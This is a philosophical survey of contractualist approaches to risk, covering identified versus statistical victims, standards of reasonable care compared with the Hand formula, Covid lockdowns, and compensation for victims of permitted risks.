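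Francis solves this by separating three roles that the strength of a claim plays. It determines how much the claim adds to the total, whether the claim is serious enough to count alongside stronger ones, and whether it can exclude weaker ones. He discounts for improbability in the first and third roles but not in the second. The table shows the result, assuming that a broken finger is a loss of 0.01 points.

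| Claim | Amount added to the total | Strength when resisting exclusion | Strength when excluding others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-in-10,000 risk of death | 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Certain broken finger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The New Yorkers' claims now count, because each of them might die. Their claims add up to 8,000, so we should save the 800. A broken finger still cannot compete with a certain death, but it can compete with a tiny risk of death, so we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. In Miners, the hundred claims of 0.2 add up to 20, twice Jones's claim. On Francis's view, we should therefore make the mine safer even in the original case, where Frick would rescue Jones. Francis says a more complicated version of the view could give identified people limited priority.

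The same reasoning applies when everyone at risk would live or die together. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, and we can either remove this risk or save a hundred Texans from certain death. On both the usual ex ante and ex post views, we should save the Texans, since each New Yorker's risk is tiny and probably no New Yorker will die. Francis holds that, as with Bill's lottery ticket, other people's risks make no difference to one person's claim. So if a New Yorker's claim still holds in the lottery, it holds here too, and 800 expected deaths outweigh a hundred certain ones.

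Joe Horton objects to theories of this kind. Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we act, but that we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. On such theories, no Californian has a claim strong enough to exclude the migraines from consideration, so we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. Horton finds it bizarre to save the Californian when we know who will die but prevent the migraines when we don't.

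Francis considers this question using the example of the screens on the backs of aircraft seats. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and in-flight entertainment accounts for between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year. Few people conclude that we must stop making them. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, it would seem much more plausible that we must stop. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing who the victims are, because the deaths from pollution are also remote and hard to trace to any factory. A fairer comparison would involve a leak that was certain to kill several people a year whom nobody could name, and in that case it is less obvious that we would keep making the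 screens.

Francis's view also keeps the ex ante answer about the hostages in opaque boxes, because none of them has a claim against the single shot.

### Other reasons to favour the known victim

Żuradzki argues that ex ante contractualism does not justify a preference for identified people, and that two other defences of this preference also fail. If we know a person only by an ID number or a genotype, he sees no moral reason to put her before someone about whom we know nothing, especially when a public official is deciding. This counts against letting a list of names decide which vaccine we should use. It has less force in Miners, where Jones's advantage lies in his prospects.

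Suppose that, without our help, Alice will die and so will one of four other women, though we don't know which. We can save Alice or the other woman, but not both. The bioethicist Norman Daniels thinks we should save Alice as a matter of fairness, because each of the four has a 75 per cent chance of surviving without our help and Alice has none.

To show that fairness doesn't always favour the identified person, Żuradzki changes the case so that all five people will die if we do nothing. We can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but we can't know beforehand which of the four it would be. If chances of survival should be shared fairly, it seems fairer to give four people a 25 per cent chance each than to give Anthony a 100 per cent chance, so the unidentified person has priority. The ex ante test still favours Anthony, because his claim is 10 and each of the others' is 2.5. Daniels's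 argument therefore supports helping the people with the worst prospects, who are not always the people we can identify.

Caspar Hare proposes that, other things being equal, we should concentrate benefits on one person rather than spread them over several. Saving Alice does something very good for her, whereas helping the other four only raises each woman's chance of survival from 75 to 100 per cent. Hare applies this only where nothing settles which of the four would otherwise have died. If one of them was already going to die but we couldn't tell which, helping the group would do something very good for her, and this reason to favour Alice would disappear. Żuradzki finds the distinction morally arbitrary. He adds that it would rarely matter in practice, because Hare holds that we have a stronger obligation to two statistical people than to one identified person, so Hare would presumably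 make the mine safer.

### Gun and Box

Zameska (2025) gives a newer argument from within the ex post view in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. You must choose between two acts. In Gun, a six-chamber revolver holds one round and someone has already spun the cylinder. You point it at a person and pull the trigger once. In Box, you destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is one-sixth either way, so Steuwer's condition that we treat equal statistical losses equally implies that you should toss a coin. Zameska argues that you must destroy the box.

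1. We owe justification to actual people. Contractualists imagine how a principle looks from a generic position, or standpoint, only so that they can take account of people they cannot identify.
2. If someone is in the box, either act is justifiable, because two people have equally strong reasons against dying.
3. If the box is empty, destroying it wrongs nobody. Firing the gun puts a real person at risk for the sake of someone who doesn't exist, and she could reasonably reject that.
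4. Destroying the box is therefore certain to be justifiable, whereas firing the gun probably isn't.

Zameska calls the standpoint of the person facing the gun definite, because we know that someone occupies it, and the standpoint of the person in the box indefinite. The position of the bullet and the contents of the box are both settled before you choose, so the difference does not depend on whether the risk is objective.

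The third step depends on judging the act by a fact you couldn't have known. A contractualist like James, who ties principles to the information people have, could justify a coin toss to the person facing the gun by saying that, on the evidence, another life was in equal danger. Zameska would answer that possible people have no reasons of their own to set against hers. But that answer is harder to accept when the stakes are unequal. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the box holds a hundred people. Destroying it now would kill about seventeen people in expectation, and the argument still seems to require it. Zameska attributes this result to the contractualist ban on adding up complaints and concedes that it may count against contractualism.

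The ban on adding up complaints is not the only cause, since the problem also arises when there is nothing to add up. Suppose the gun has a thousand chambers and one round, and the box is 99.9 per cent likely to hold one person. Zameska suggests that contractualists might discount a complaint by the chance that nobody occupies the standpoint, but not by the chance that a definite person escapes harm. The person facing the gun would then have a complaint of 10 and the person in the box one of 9.99, so you should destroy the box and almost certainly kill someone to spare another person a one-in-a-thousand risk. Zameska officially argues only about cases with equal expected losses and leaves the discounting for later work. Otsuka and Rüger avoid the result because they discount by the chance that anyone suffers the harm, but they then have no reason to treat Gun and Box differently.

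If the argument succeeds, it gives identified people a limited priority. They have this priority because they certainly exist, and knowing who they are is usually good evidence of that. The argument does little for Jones, however, because the hundred miners are also actual people, even though a description such as "the miner who will die" might fit none of them. When philosophers stipulate that a risk is sure to kill someone, as in Dust, Zameska's reason for favouring the identified person disappears.

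### Do people in fact favour identified victims?

Psychologists ask whether people give more to identified victims, which is separate from whether they should. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, came closest to the philosophers' distinction. In one experiment, participants who had kept a sum of money could share it with others who had lost theirs. They gave more when a number had already determined the recipient than when it was about to determine them, although they learned nothing else about that person. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when they read that the charity had already selected the family than when they read that it would select one.

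In the better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and short description of a little girl gave $2.83 on average, while people who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Others first read a short lesson about the tendency to give more to identified victims. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the facts, so the lesson reduced giving to the girl and barely increased giving in response to the facts.

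In 2023 Maier and colleagues published a replication in which about a thousand participants made hypothetical donations, and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with an effect size of zero and an upper limit of 0.3 per cent of the variation in donations, compared with about 6 per cent in the original experiment. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 results by Lee and Feeley had found a weak average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed it to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

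Other findings are mixed. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them willing to donate more. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) found larger donations to identified people, but only among participants in a negative mood. The large effect in the 2006 paper is therefore probably not real, or at least not general.

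The replication is less informative about the experiments with determined recipients, because it did not repeat them. A photograph and a story differ from statistics in several ways at once, including vividness and the number of people described. These studies also do not compare a certain death with a small risk of death, which is the choice in Miners. Żuradzki adds that he knows of no experiment that distinguishes victims whose identity is settled but unknown from victims whose identity is not yet settled.

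Frick says that priority for identified people matches many people's intuitions, and the failed replication gives some reason to doubt that those intuitions are so common. But how much someone donates is poor evidence of what she thinks she owes, and Frick's argument from Ann and Bob does not depend on whether people give more to a child shown in a photograph.

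## Can the test ground a standard of reasonable care without adding up expected harm?

A builder or factory owner who imposes risks usually has to decide how much to spend on safety before going ahead. Scanlon thought in 1998 that people may impose risks if they take reasonable precautions, but he left open what makes a precaution reasonable. Negligence law gives a precise answer, but contractualists cannot simply adopt it because it adds up expected harm across people.

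### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand stated this answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden B of a precaution (here, keeping an attendant on board) with the probability P of an accident without it and the loss L the accident would cause. The owner is negligent if B is less than P × L, the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. When an activity endangers many people, we add up the expected harm to all of them. Regulators use a similar rule. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015) cites an order by President Reagan, which Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed, telling federal agencies to choose rules that maximise net benefits to society.

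Fried imagines a city that wants to build a stadium. If the city spends 1 million dollars on protecting passers-by during construction, we can expect four of them to die. If it spends 10 million we can expect two deaths, and if it spends 50 billion, one. No amount would prevent every death. Suppose we value a death at 12 million dollars, close to the figure American agencies use. Going from 1 million to 10 million costs 9 million and prevents two deaths, valued at 24 million in total, so the formula requires it. Going on to 50 billion would prevent only one more death, so the formula does not require that.

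Scanlon thought contractualists could set a different standard of care from the one reached by adding up expected harm. He took adding up to imply that a builder may be less careful the more valuable the building is, whereas we expect the same safety for workers on a family house as for workers on a public bridge. Fried replies that this misunderstands the method. The building's value matters to whether it should be built at all. After that, the right level of care depends only on what each further precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. If contractualists want a different standard, they have to weigh those two things differently.

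### When the two tests agree

Suppose that n people all have the same prospect under each option, including the same share of any costs. Everyone's complaint against an option is then the same size, so the strongest complaint equals the total divided by n. Dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order, so the ex ante test picks the same option as adding up complaints. The two methods also agree whenever one option is best for everybody, even if some people gain more from it than others. They can pick different options when people's interests conflict, because the risks or costs fall unevenly or because people feel differently about the same risk.

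Three invented cases show how. In each, a chemical plant creates a risk of death that a 20-million-dollar precaution would remove.

In Town, each of a million residents faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a precaution against it would cost each of them 20 dollars. The Hand formula does not require the precaution, because it would cost 20 million dollars in total and the expected loss is one death, valued at 12 million dollars. Each resident's expected loss is 12 dollars, so paying 20 dollars to avoid it would leave her 8 dollars worse off. Nobody therefore has an ex ante complaint against omitting the precaution.

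In Neighbours, only the ten residents who live beside the plant bear the risk, and each has a one-in-ten chance of death. All million residents would still share the cost. The total expected loss is the same as in Town, so the Hand formula still does not require the precaution. But each neighbour has an expected loss of 1.2 million dollars, while nobody else would lose more than 20 dollars by paying, so the ex ante test requires the precaution.

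In Owners, a plant's emissions expose each of 100 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a precaution would cost each of the plant's hundred owners 200,000 dollars. The expected loss is a hundred deaths, valued at 1.2 billion dollars, and the precaution would cost 20 million in total, so the Hand formula requires it. But no member of the public has a complaint of more than 12 dollars, while each owner has a complaint of 200,000 dollars against the precaution, so the ex ante test lets the owners go without it.

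| | Total expected loss | Total cost | Expected loss to each person at risk | Cost to each payer | Hand formula | Ex ante test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | $12 million | $20 million | $12 | $20 | Not required | Not required |
| Neighbours | $12 million | $20 million | $1.2 million | $20 | Not required | Required |
| Owners | $1.2 billion | $20 million | $12 | $200,000 | Required | Not required |

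Let B be the total cost, spread evenly over m people, and let L now be the total expected loss, spread evenly over n people. The Hand formula requires the precaution if B is less than L. The ex ante test requires it if B/m is less than L/n, which means B is less than L × m/n. The test therefore multiplies the expected loss by m/n, the number of payers per person at risk. In Town this makes no difference, since m and n are equal. In Neighbours the test multiplies the loss by about 100,000, and in Owners it divides the loss by a million.

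The test is thus stricter than the Hand formula about concentrated risks and more lenient about dispersed ones, sometimes by a very wide margin. In Neighbours, it would require every resident to pay 10,000 dollars, or 10 billion in total, to prevent one expected death. In Owners, it would not require the hundred owners to spend more than 1,200 dollars in total to prevent a hundred expected deaths. Frick could let reasons of well-being override both results, as he does when many miners are at risk, but then the ex ante test would no longer set the standard of care.

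The results also depend on who pays. If one person owned the plant in Neighbours and had to pay the 20 million herself, her complaint would be stronger than any neighbour's, so the test would let her leave them in danger. It seems wrong for a factory's duty of care to depend on how many shareholders it has. Contractualists can partly answer this objection by considering more options. If the owners in Owners could recover the cost by charging each of the 100 million people 20 cents, everyone at risk would be 11.80 better off and the owners would lose nothing, so the test would require the precaution too. In Neighbours, the town might pay the ten people to move away for much less than 20 million. Where a community can spread costs, it can often find an option that satisfies both standards.

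Measuring complaints in money also distorts the comparison, because losing $200,000 burdens a rich owner less than a poor one. But the result in Owners would reverse only if a dollar mattered more than 16,000 times as much to a member of the public as to an owner.

The figure of 12 million dollars per death may be too low for large risks. Economists estimate such figures from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay 12 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million risk may want far more than 1.2 million to run a one-in-ten risk. If each of the ten neighbours wanted more than 2 million, the total would exceed 20 million and the Hand formula would require the precaution after all. Fried makes the general point that a properly done cost-benefit analysis already reflects how much more people fear serious harms than trivial ones. This explains some of the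 apparent conflict between the tests in Neighbours, but not the conflict over a precaution costing 10 billion.

### Fried's challenge and James's reply

Fried doubts that any refinement will give contractualists a standard of their own. People have an interest in pursuing their own projects and an interest in not being physically harmed by other people's projects. Since most projects carry some risk to others, we cannot fully protect either interest without sacrificing some of the other. Crime is an easy case because we give no weight to the freedom to commit it, and making the bed is easy because the danger is negligible. Everything in between requires a compromise, and she thinks that words like "reasonable" and "negligent" are only different ways of describing that compromise. In her view, any workable compromise must let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious risk to one.

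She accepts that the ex ante view is a genuine alternative to adding up in cases like Neighbours, where people can tell in advance that they will bear more than their share of the risk. But she thinks such cases are uncommon, and that contractualists will back down when protecting these people becomes expensive. She imagines a toxic waste dump that would lower land values less in a poor town than in the richer ones nearby, so adding up costs favours putting it there. She has some sympathy with giving the poor town's residents a veto, but many public works burden one group more than others, and if every such group had a veto, we would soon be unable to build anything. Giving the residents extra votes instead raises the question of how many each should get. Her later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, extends the criticism to ex ante contractualism as a whole. She grants there that looking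 at expected outcomes removes the paradox that an act's wrongness depends on its consequences, but argues that other problems confine the view to "a small set of stylized cases".

Contractualists can still say something about ordinary risks. They have always allowed one person's loss to be weighed against another's, and they object only to deciding by the number of people affected. The ex ante test gives a verdict in all three plant cases without counting anybody, so risk can be regulated in this way. But some of the verdicts are hard to accept. Owners is a worse problem for the test than the cases Fried stresses, because the test protects people too little in Owners and too much in Fried's cases. Owners is also not an especially unusual case, since a small number of firms often pollute the air of a great many people.

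James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, separates "bad aggregation", which is characteristic of utilitarianism, from "good aggregation", which he considers unavoidable and appropriate in public life. An official may use a rule that adds up costs and benefits, such as the Hand formula, even though the justification for the rule does not add them up. Her use of the rule must instead be justifiable to each person who will live under it. Suppose a safety agency will make thousands of decisions, and nobody can predict which ones will favour them. Each person will sometimes be a neighbour and sometimes a taxpayer, so over time the Hand formula offers everyone the best prospect. Contractualists can therefore approve of it as a working rule while rejecting it as an account of why anything is right or wrong.

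James holds that general benefit in advance is not enough, and adds the condition that nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks the rule exposes her to. The ten neighbours meet the first requirement if they once had the same chance as anyone of living beside a plant, but they have a strong complaint by the time the agency considers their plant. Frick's Decomposition Test supports their complaint, because it requires us to justify each action when we take it. The condition also affects risks at work, where James holds that we can require employers to keep improving safety even if a practice is justified overall, because such improvements are affordable.

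This considerably narrows the disagreement with Fried. She says that contractualists may have a different reason for arriving at roughly the same policies as cost-benefit analysis, and that this difference may be important, though it is not her subject. James mostly offers a different reason. He also offers a different policy, but only for people who can see in advance that the rule will burden them much more than it burdens others, and Fried concedes that the ex ante view is distinctive for these people.

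### The farmer under the flight path

Scanlon raised the case of poor people who bear the risks of flying without sharing its benefits. Later writers replaced them with an Amish farmer who rejects modern transport on religious grounds, lives under a flight path, and is killed by a piece of falling aircraft. On the ex post view, his complaint is as strong as that of Bob, the pedestrian, and unlike Bob he gained nothing from the activity that killed him.

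The ex ante test can deal with the farmer quite easily. Suppose his risk of dying in this way is one in ten million a year, an expected loss of $1.20, and that an ordinary traveller would lose $500 a year if we banned flying. The traveller has the stronger complaint, so we may permit flying. The number of travellers doesn't matter, because one would be enough. But we cannot tell the farmer that the arrangement was good for him, only that he stood to lose much less than a traveller would have lost from a ban.

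Many contractualists want to tell the farmer more than this, so they argue that principles should cover all risky activity together, not just flying. The farmer also imposes risks on others when he drives an unlit buggy at dusk or burns stubble beside a road. He therefore has reason to want a general permission to impose modest risks with due care, and the aircraft operators rely on the same permission. Scanlon encourages this approach by asking us to consider the consequences of everyone's following a principle over a lifetime.

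It is hard to say how broadly we should group risks when we judge them. Sven Ove Hansson, whose proposal Morgan-Knapp examines, holds that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social practice of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. He rejects judging each chemical pollutant separately, because some people will never use the products that a particular chemical helps to make. He also rejects judging all of society's risks together, because a New York regulator deciding on hydraulic fracturing, the extraction of gas by breaking up rock, would then have to consider how much Californians gain from aviation. He settles on sectors, such as transport or health care. Morgan-Knapp replies that the transport sector as a whole probably leaves the Amish worse off, so this solution would require everyone else to travel by horse and buggy. It is also unclear why we should judge all transport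 together instead of roads alone.

Fried thinks some pooling is hard to avoid but doubts that it helps much. We could rarely identify in advance the people who will lose over a lifetime. Even if we did and gave them a veto, we would not know which of the many risks they face to prohibit.

Pooling activities may reintroduce adding up expected harm. The more activities we pool, the more likely it is that a person's bad luck in one is offset by good luck in another. If these differences cancelled out completely, everyone would have the same lifetime prospect under any set of rules. The rules with the highest total would then be best for each person, and the ex ante test would recommend the Hand formula for every activity. The effect would be the same as aggregation, but it would hardly be objectionable, since nobody would be sacrificing herself for others.

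In practice the differences don't cancel out. Poor people tend to live nearer to factories and busy roads, and the Amish gain less than others from almost everything. Here pooling can do harm, because it lets us justify the ten neighbours' one-in-ten risk of death by pointing out that industrial society benefits them overall. They could answer that society could keep all its other rules and spend 20 dollars per resident on the precaution, so they need not choose between accepting every rule and living without industry. Relative to this alternative, they have a complaint of about 1.2 million dollars, however much they gain from everything else. Pooling can show that a person has reason to accept some system of risks, but not that she must accept the existing one.

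Applying the test to principles instead of single acts makes it a little stricter about dispersed risk, but does not remove its tolerance of such risk. Suppose that thousands of plants like the one in Owners each expose the same 100 million people to a one-in-a-million risk, and each belongs to a different hundred owners. A member of the public may add up her own risks, since she bears all of them, whereas each owner pays only once. With about 17,000 plants, her lifetime risk reaches 1.7 per cent, her expected loss passes 200,000 dollars, and the test requires every plant to take the precaution. With slightly fewer plants, the test would not require it, although more than 1.6 million people could be expected to die and the precautions would cost only about 200,000 dollars per life.

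### Stricter standards of care

Contractualists who find the Hand formula too permissive have tried to raise the standard in other ways. Morgan-Knapp hopes to support the Precautionary Principle, which says that environmental regulators should be more cautious than expected value calculations recommend. He accepts that contractualism gives no support to extra caution when everyone is in the same position. If pollution gives each of a million people a one-in-500,000 risk of fatal cancer, and each can expect to gain more from the industry than she loses, then nobody can reasonably object, even though about two of them can be expected to die.

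The position changes once we can tell who is likely to lose. Morgan-Knapp notes that if gas companies drilled near his home, he would face risks to his health but have no drilling rights worth selling. His rule is that people may carry out risky activities only in ways whose expected value is not negative for anyone. Regulators should therefore pay special attention to whoever has most to lose. For example, when they decide how strong a well's casing must be to keep gas out of drinking water, they should not let lower prices for customers offset the danger to a household that gains nothing from them. Where no precaution can remove the risk, as with the farmer and the aircraft, they can direct some of the benefits to the people at risk, perhaps by taxing air travel to fund their schools or medical care.

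In Owners, his rule protects people whom the ex ante test ignores. If the 100 million gain nothing from the plant, each of them expects to lose 12 dollars, and the owners must either take the precaution, which is by far the cheaper choice, or give everyone something worth 12 dollars. But the rule compares an activity only with not having it. Suppose the plant's products are worth 15 dollars to each person. Everybody is then 3 dollars better off, so the owners satisfy the rule without the precaution, although for 20 million dollars they could prevent a hundred expected deaths. A standard of reasonable care has to compare an activity with safer versions of itself, and the ex ante test at least does this.

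The legal scholar Gregory Keating, whom Fried discusses, bases the standard of care on the kind of harm. Because some severe injuries cannot be repaired afterward, he thinks we must take stringent precautions before imposing a risk of them. For lesser injuries he accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis and relies on compensation to make the result fair. American accident law already includes norms that require stringent precautions. A safety norm requires precautions until no significant risk remains, and a feasibility norm requires as much precaution as possible without endangering the activity's survival.

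A feasibility norm would probably require the precaution in both Neighbours and Owners. Neither the Hand formula nor the ex ante test requires it in both. But in Town, if a one-in-a-million risk of death is significant enough for the norm to apply, and 20 dollars is affordable, the town must take a precaution that every resident would rather do without. Fried asks why we should give more weight to a serious harm than its possible victims do. She also points out that nearly any activity could in the worst case kill somebody, so a rule based only on the severity of harm would apply to practically everything. If Keating avoids this by giving improbable harms less weight, he has to explain how his standard differs from a sum that counts serious harms more heavily.

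People also disagree about how much safety is worth, which is why Tobey Scharding's *Contractualism and risk preferences* bases the limit on a population's average attitude to risk. Suppose that in Town nine-tenths of the residents would pay 8 dollars to avoid the risk and the rest would pay 40. If the precaution costs each resident 20 dollars, each cautious resident has a complaint of 20 dollars against omitting it, and each of the others has a complaint of 12 dollars against buying it. The cautious residents' complaint is larger, so the ex ante test requires the precaution. But residents would pay 11.20 dollars on average, so neither an average-based standard nor the Hand formula would require it.

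Using the average therefore brings contractualists back to the same verdict as adding up expected harm in cases like this one, but the average depends on how many people hold each attitude. If cautious residents made up half the town, the average would rise to 24 dollars and the precaution would be required, even though each resident would have the same amount to gain or lose as before. A contractualist who adopts the average needs to show that a cautious person could not reasonably reject it. One possible argument is that officials cannot set a separate level of clean air for each household, so they have to choose some representative attitude. That seems a sound practical reason, but it doesn't explain why they should choose the average and not something more cautious.

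James Lenman (2008) proposes that the view from before an act and the view from after it should constrain each other. He applies this to Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver must be able to justify himself to the grieving parents as well as to people considering the risk in advance. But the parents must take into account what he could have known, and if they do, Lenman thinks they will conclude that he was not to blame.

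Fried objects that if the parents may complain only when the driver was careless given what he knew, their view adds nothing to an ex ante standard, and that if they may sometimes complain even though he took every reasonable care, whether he acted wrongly depends on luck. Lenman can reply that asking what we could say to the parents helps us find out what care is reasonable, since people setting a standard in advance may not take a one-in-a-million death seriously. This is useful advice, but it gives us a check on our judgement rather than a separate measure of care. In Town we could tell a bereaved family that the precaution was worth less than it cost to every resident, including the one who died. The ex ante and ex post views already disagree about whether the family would have to accept this.

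Like James, Lenman thinks that a government setting a speed limit must consider risks too small to concern any one driver, so he holds governments to a stricter standard than individuals. Fried replies that the conduct and its dangers are the same either way. It would make no sense to let each driver drive at 40 miles an hour because the risk she imposes is small, and then set a limit of 25 because everyone's risks together are large. But if the driver's duty is to follow the limit that a careful authority would set, the two standards are the same.

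### Lockdowns

The Covid-19 pandemic tested these ideas in practice. In September 2020, students at Manchester Metropolitan University were in effect unable to leave their accommodation. Most had little to fear from the virus, so the restriction was not in their interests. Its main purpose was to protect older people. A cost-benefit analysis would compare the total losses from such restrictions with the total value of preventing illness and death.

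Some contractualists objected that this total includes losses that are irrelevant to a decision about life and death. If fifty million people each lose 100 dollars' worth of minor pleasures, such as morning coffee in a café, the total is 5 billion dollars, which counts as much as about 417 deaths. The ex ante test compares people one by one, so these minor losses cannot combine to outweigh the complaint of someone whom a lockdown protects from a substantial risk. The test does add up small losses within one person's life. If a term away from school costs a child 500 dollars a year over forty working years, she has a complaint worth 20,000 dollars.

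Suppose that reopening schools would raise each older person's risk of death by one in 2,000, an expected loss of 6,000 dollars per person. Under the test, the schools should reopen because a child's complaint against keeping them closed is stronger. The Hand formula gives the same answer unless older people outnumber the children by more than ten to three.

Now suppose that nineteen other activities are closed, that each matters as much to a different group, and that reopening any of them would add the same risk. If the government considers the activities one at a time, it reopens all twenty, because each group's complaint of 20,000 dollars is stronger than the older person's complaint of 6,000. Each older person's risk then rises by one in a hundred, and her complaint against the whole programme is 120,000 dollars. If the government considers the activities together, it minimises the strongest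 complaint by reopening no more than three. Reopening a fourth would give each older person a complaint of 24,000 dollars, more than anyone has against staying closed.

The test thus gives opposite results depending on whether the government decides activity by activity or all at once. Considering the activities together seems right, since the same older person bears all twenty risks. But the test doesn't determine which three to reopen, and the other seventeen groups may be much larger than the three. The Hand formula avoids this difficulty because it gives the same answer in whatever order the government decides, at least while each reopening adds a fixed amount of risk.

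Contractualists also argued that lockdowns differ from other health measures because people who carry a virus endanger others. Forcing women to attend breast screening would be wrong even if it did more good than harm, but someone who poses a risk to others may have to accept limits on her freedom. Some concluded that, since anyone may be infectious, we should start with a strict lockdown of everyone and then ask which groups have complaints strong enough to justify an exemption. Critics replied that this gets the burden of proof backwards. By that reasoning, every outbreak of the common cold would begin with a presumption that nurseries should close. Public health policy normally starts with the least restrictive measure and needs a reason to go further.

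If we apply the test strictly, the starting point shouldn't matter, because the test compares every option with every other. But it does matter when the estimates are too uncertain to settle which complaint is stronger, as they often were in 2020. Nobody could say with much confidence how many infections a closed school prevented or how a lost term would affect a child's later life. A presumption for or against restrictions then decides the question, and the formula for comparing prospects cannot supply that presumption.

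The test does explain why the same restriction could be right in one city and wrong in another. One student's evening out adds almost nothing to any older person's risk, so we have to assess a rule for all students, as a traffic authority does for drivers. Suppose that confining them costs each student the equivalent of 3,000 dollars. Where the virus is spreading fast and the rule cuts an older resident's risk of death by one in 2,000, her complaint is equivalent to 6,000 dollars and is stronger than any student's. Where cases are few and the rule cuts her risk by one in 100,000, her complaint is equivalent to only 120 dollars, and the students should be free to go out, however many older people live there.

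## What is owed to people harmed by a permitted risk?

Builders and airlines that take every reasonable precaution will still sometimes hurt somebody. Whether they were permitted to run the risk is a separate question from who should bear the cost of the injury. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker who breaks into a stranger's cabin and ransacks it to save his own life. He may do this, but he owes the owner for the damage. Chapman, introducing a collection of essays on compensatory justice, describes the break-in as a justified invasion of the owner's rights that creates an imbalance only compensation can correct. Conversely, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has acted wrongly but owes no compensation, because he injured no one.

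In negligence law, as *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition* explains, the reasonableness of a risk determines both whether the defendant is liable and whether the victim is entitled to compensation. A victim of reasonable conduct therefore gets nothing. *The Domain of Torts* opens with *Losee v. Buchanan*, a nineteenth-century case in which a steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. The New York court held that society must have factories and railroads, and that the neighbour was already compensated "by the general good, in which he shares". Many people would not accept this. In four studies of accidents between strangers, reported in Sanders, Kugler and colleagues' *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, a substantial share of participants held people liable even when they had not been negligent, though the proportion varied with the situation.

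### Twelve dollars in advance

The court's answer fails for anyone who does not share in the general good, such as the Amish farmer under the flight path. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Richard Endörfer asks what we owe him. In Endörfer's version of the case, the farmer, Jeb, survives the falling debris but loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without ever flying, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. By "compensation" Endörfer means any benefit we owe someone in Jeb's position, whether or not anybody has wronged him.

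1. Flying is competitive ex ante. Even before any accident, Jeb can only lose by it and travellers can only gain.
2. The ex ante test still permits flying, because a traveller would lose more from a ban.
3. The test also requires compensation if it costs nobody very much. Inspecting aircraft improves Jeb's prospect by making an injury less likely, and compensation improves it by making an injury less bad. He can therefore reject a principle that offers him neither.
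4. But a small payment to everyone at risk, made in advance, improves Jeb's prospect as much as a promise to pay the full cost of an injury if it happens. On the ex ante view he has no reason to reject the small payment in favour of the promise.
5. If Jeb has accepted the small payment and debris then hits him, he has already received everything he was owed.

Endörfer calls this result callous and names the argument the callousness objection. In the original figures, 500,000 dollars would compensate for the loss of an arm, so the advance payment is 50 cents.

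The contrast is greater when the injury is worse. Suppose the debris leaves its victims needing lifelong care, so that full compensation is 12 million dollars, and 100 million travellers share the cost. The table compares four ways of treating the people under the flight paths, assuming that flying is permitted.

| | Prospect of each person at risk | Final position of someone the debris misses | Final position of someone it hits | Expected cost to each traveller |
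|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −$12 | 0 | −$12,000,000 | 0 |
| $12 million after an injury | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.20 |
| $12 in advance | 0 | +$12 | −$11,999,988 | $1.20 |
| $15 in advance | +$3 | +$15 | −$11,999,985 | $1.50 |

The people at risk have no reason in advance to prefer 12 million dollars after an injury to 12 dollars now. The 15-dollar payment is worth 3 dollars more to each of them than either, and no traveller pays more than $1.50 for it. The ex ante test therefore requires the 15-dollar payment, although about ten people are expected to be gravely injured and to have received only 15 dollars each.

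### Replies for the ex ante view

One reply is that people have a duty to help Jeb whatever they paid him beforehand. Rahul Kumar, who holds the ex ante view, makes this point about a similar case. Endörfer responds with a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, such as stopping the bleeding and driving Jeb to hospital, then leaving him without an income or a prosthesis that others could easily have paid for is still callous. If it covers his whole loss, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They could then permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose the advantage of being less prohibitive.

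Accepting a generous duty weakens the ex ante view less than this suggests. It would still be the less prohibitive view wherever the victim dies, because aid cannot help a dead person. Ex ante contractualists can also explain why the duty is generous. Frick's Decomposition Test requires us to justify each action when we take it, and refusing to help Jeb after the accident is a new decision. By then he is certain to lose 12 million dollars, and each traveller would lose 12 cents if together they covered his loss, so the test requires them to pay. James similarly thinks that when courts consider compensation for a past wrong, the question on the ex ante view is still what efforts we can reasonably expect of people from then on.

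But this reply would give the same claim to a man who lost his arm to lightning. It makes Jeb's claim depend on his need rather than on the flights that injured him, so it doesn't explain why travellers in particular should pay.

Another reply, from Cai (2022) in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, is that a guarantee of compensation would reduce the anxiety of everyone exposed to a risk. Endörfer seems right to answer that people routinely live with tiny risks without much anxiety, and that a little more money in advance would make up for whatever anxiety remained.

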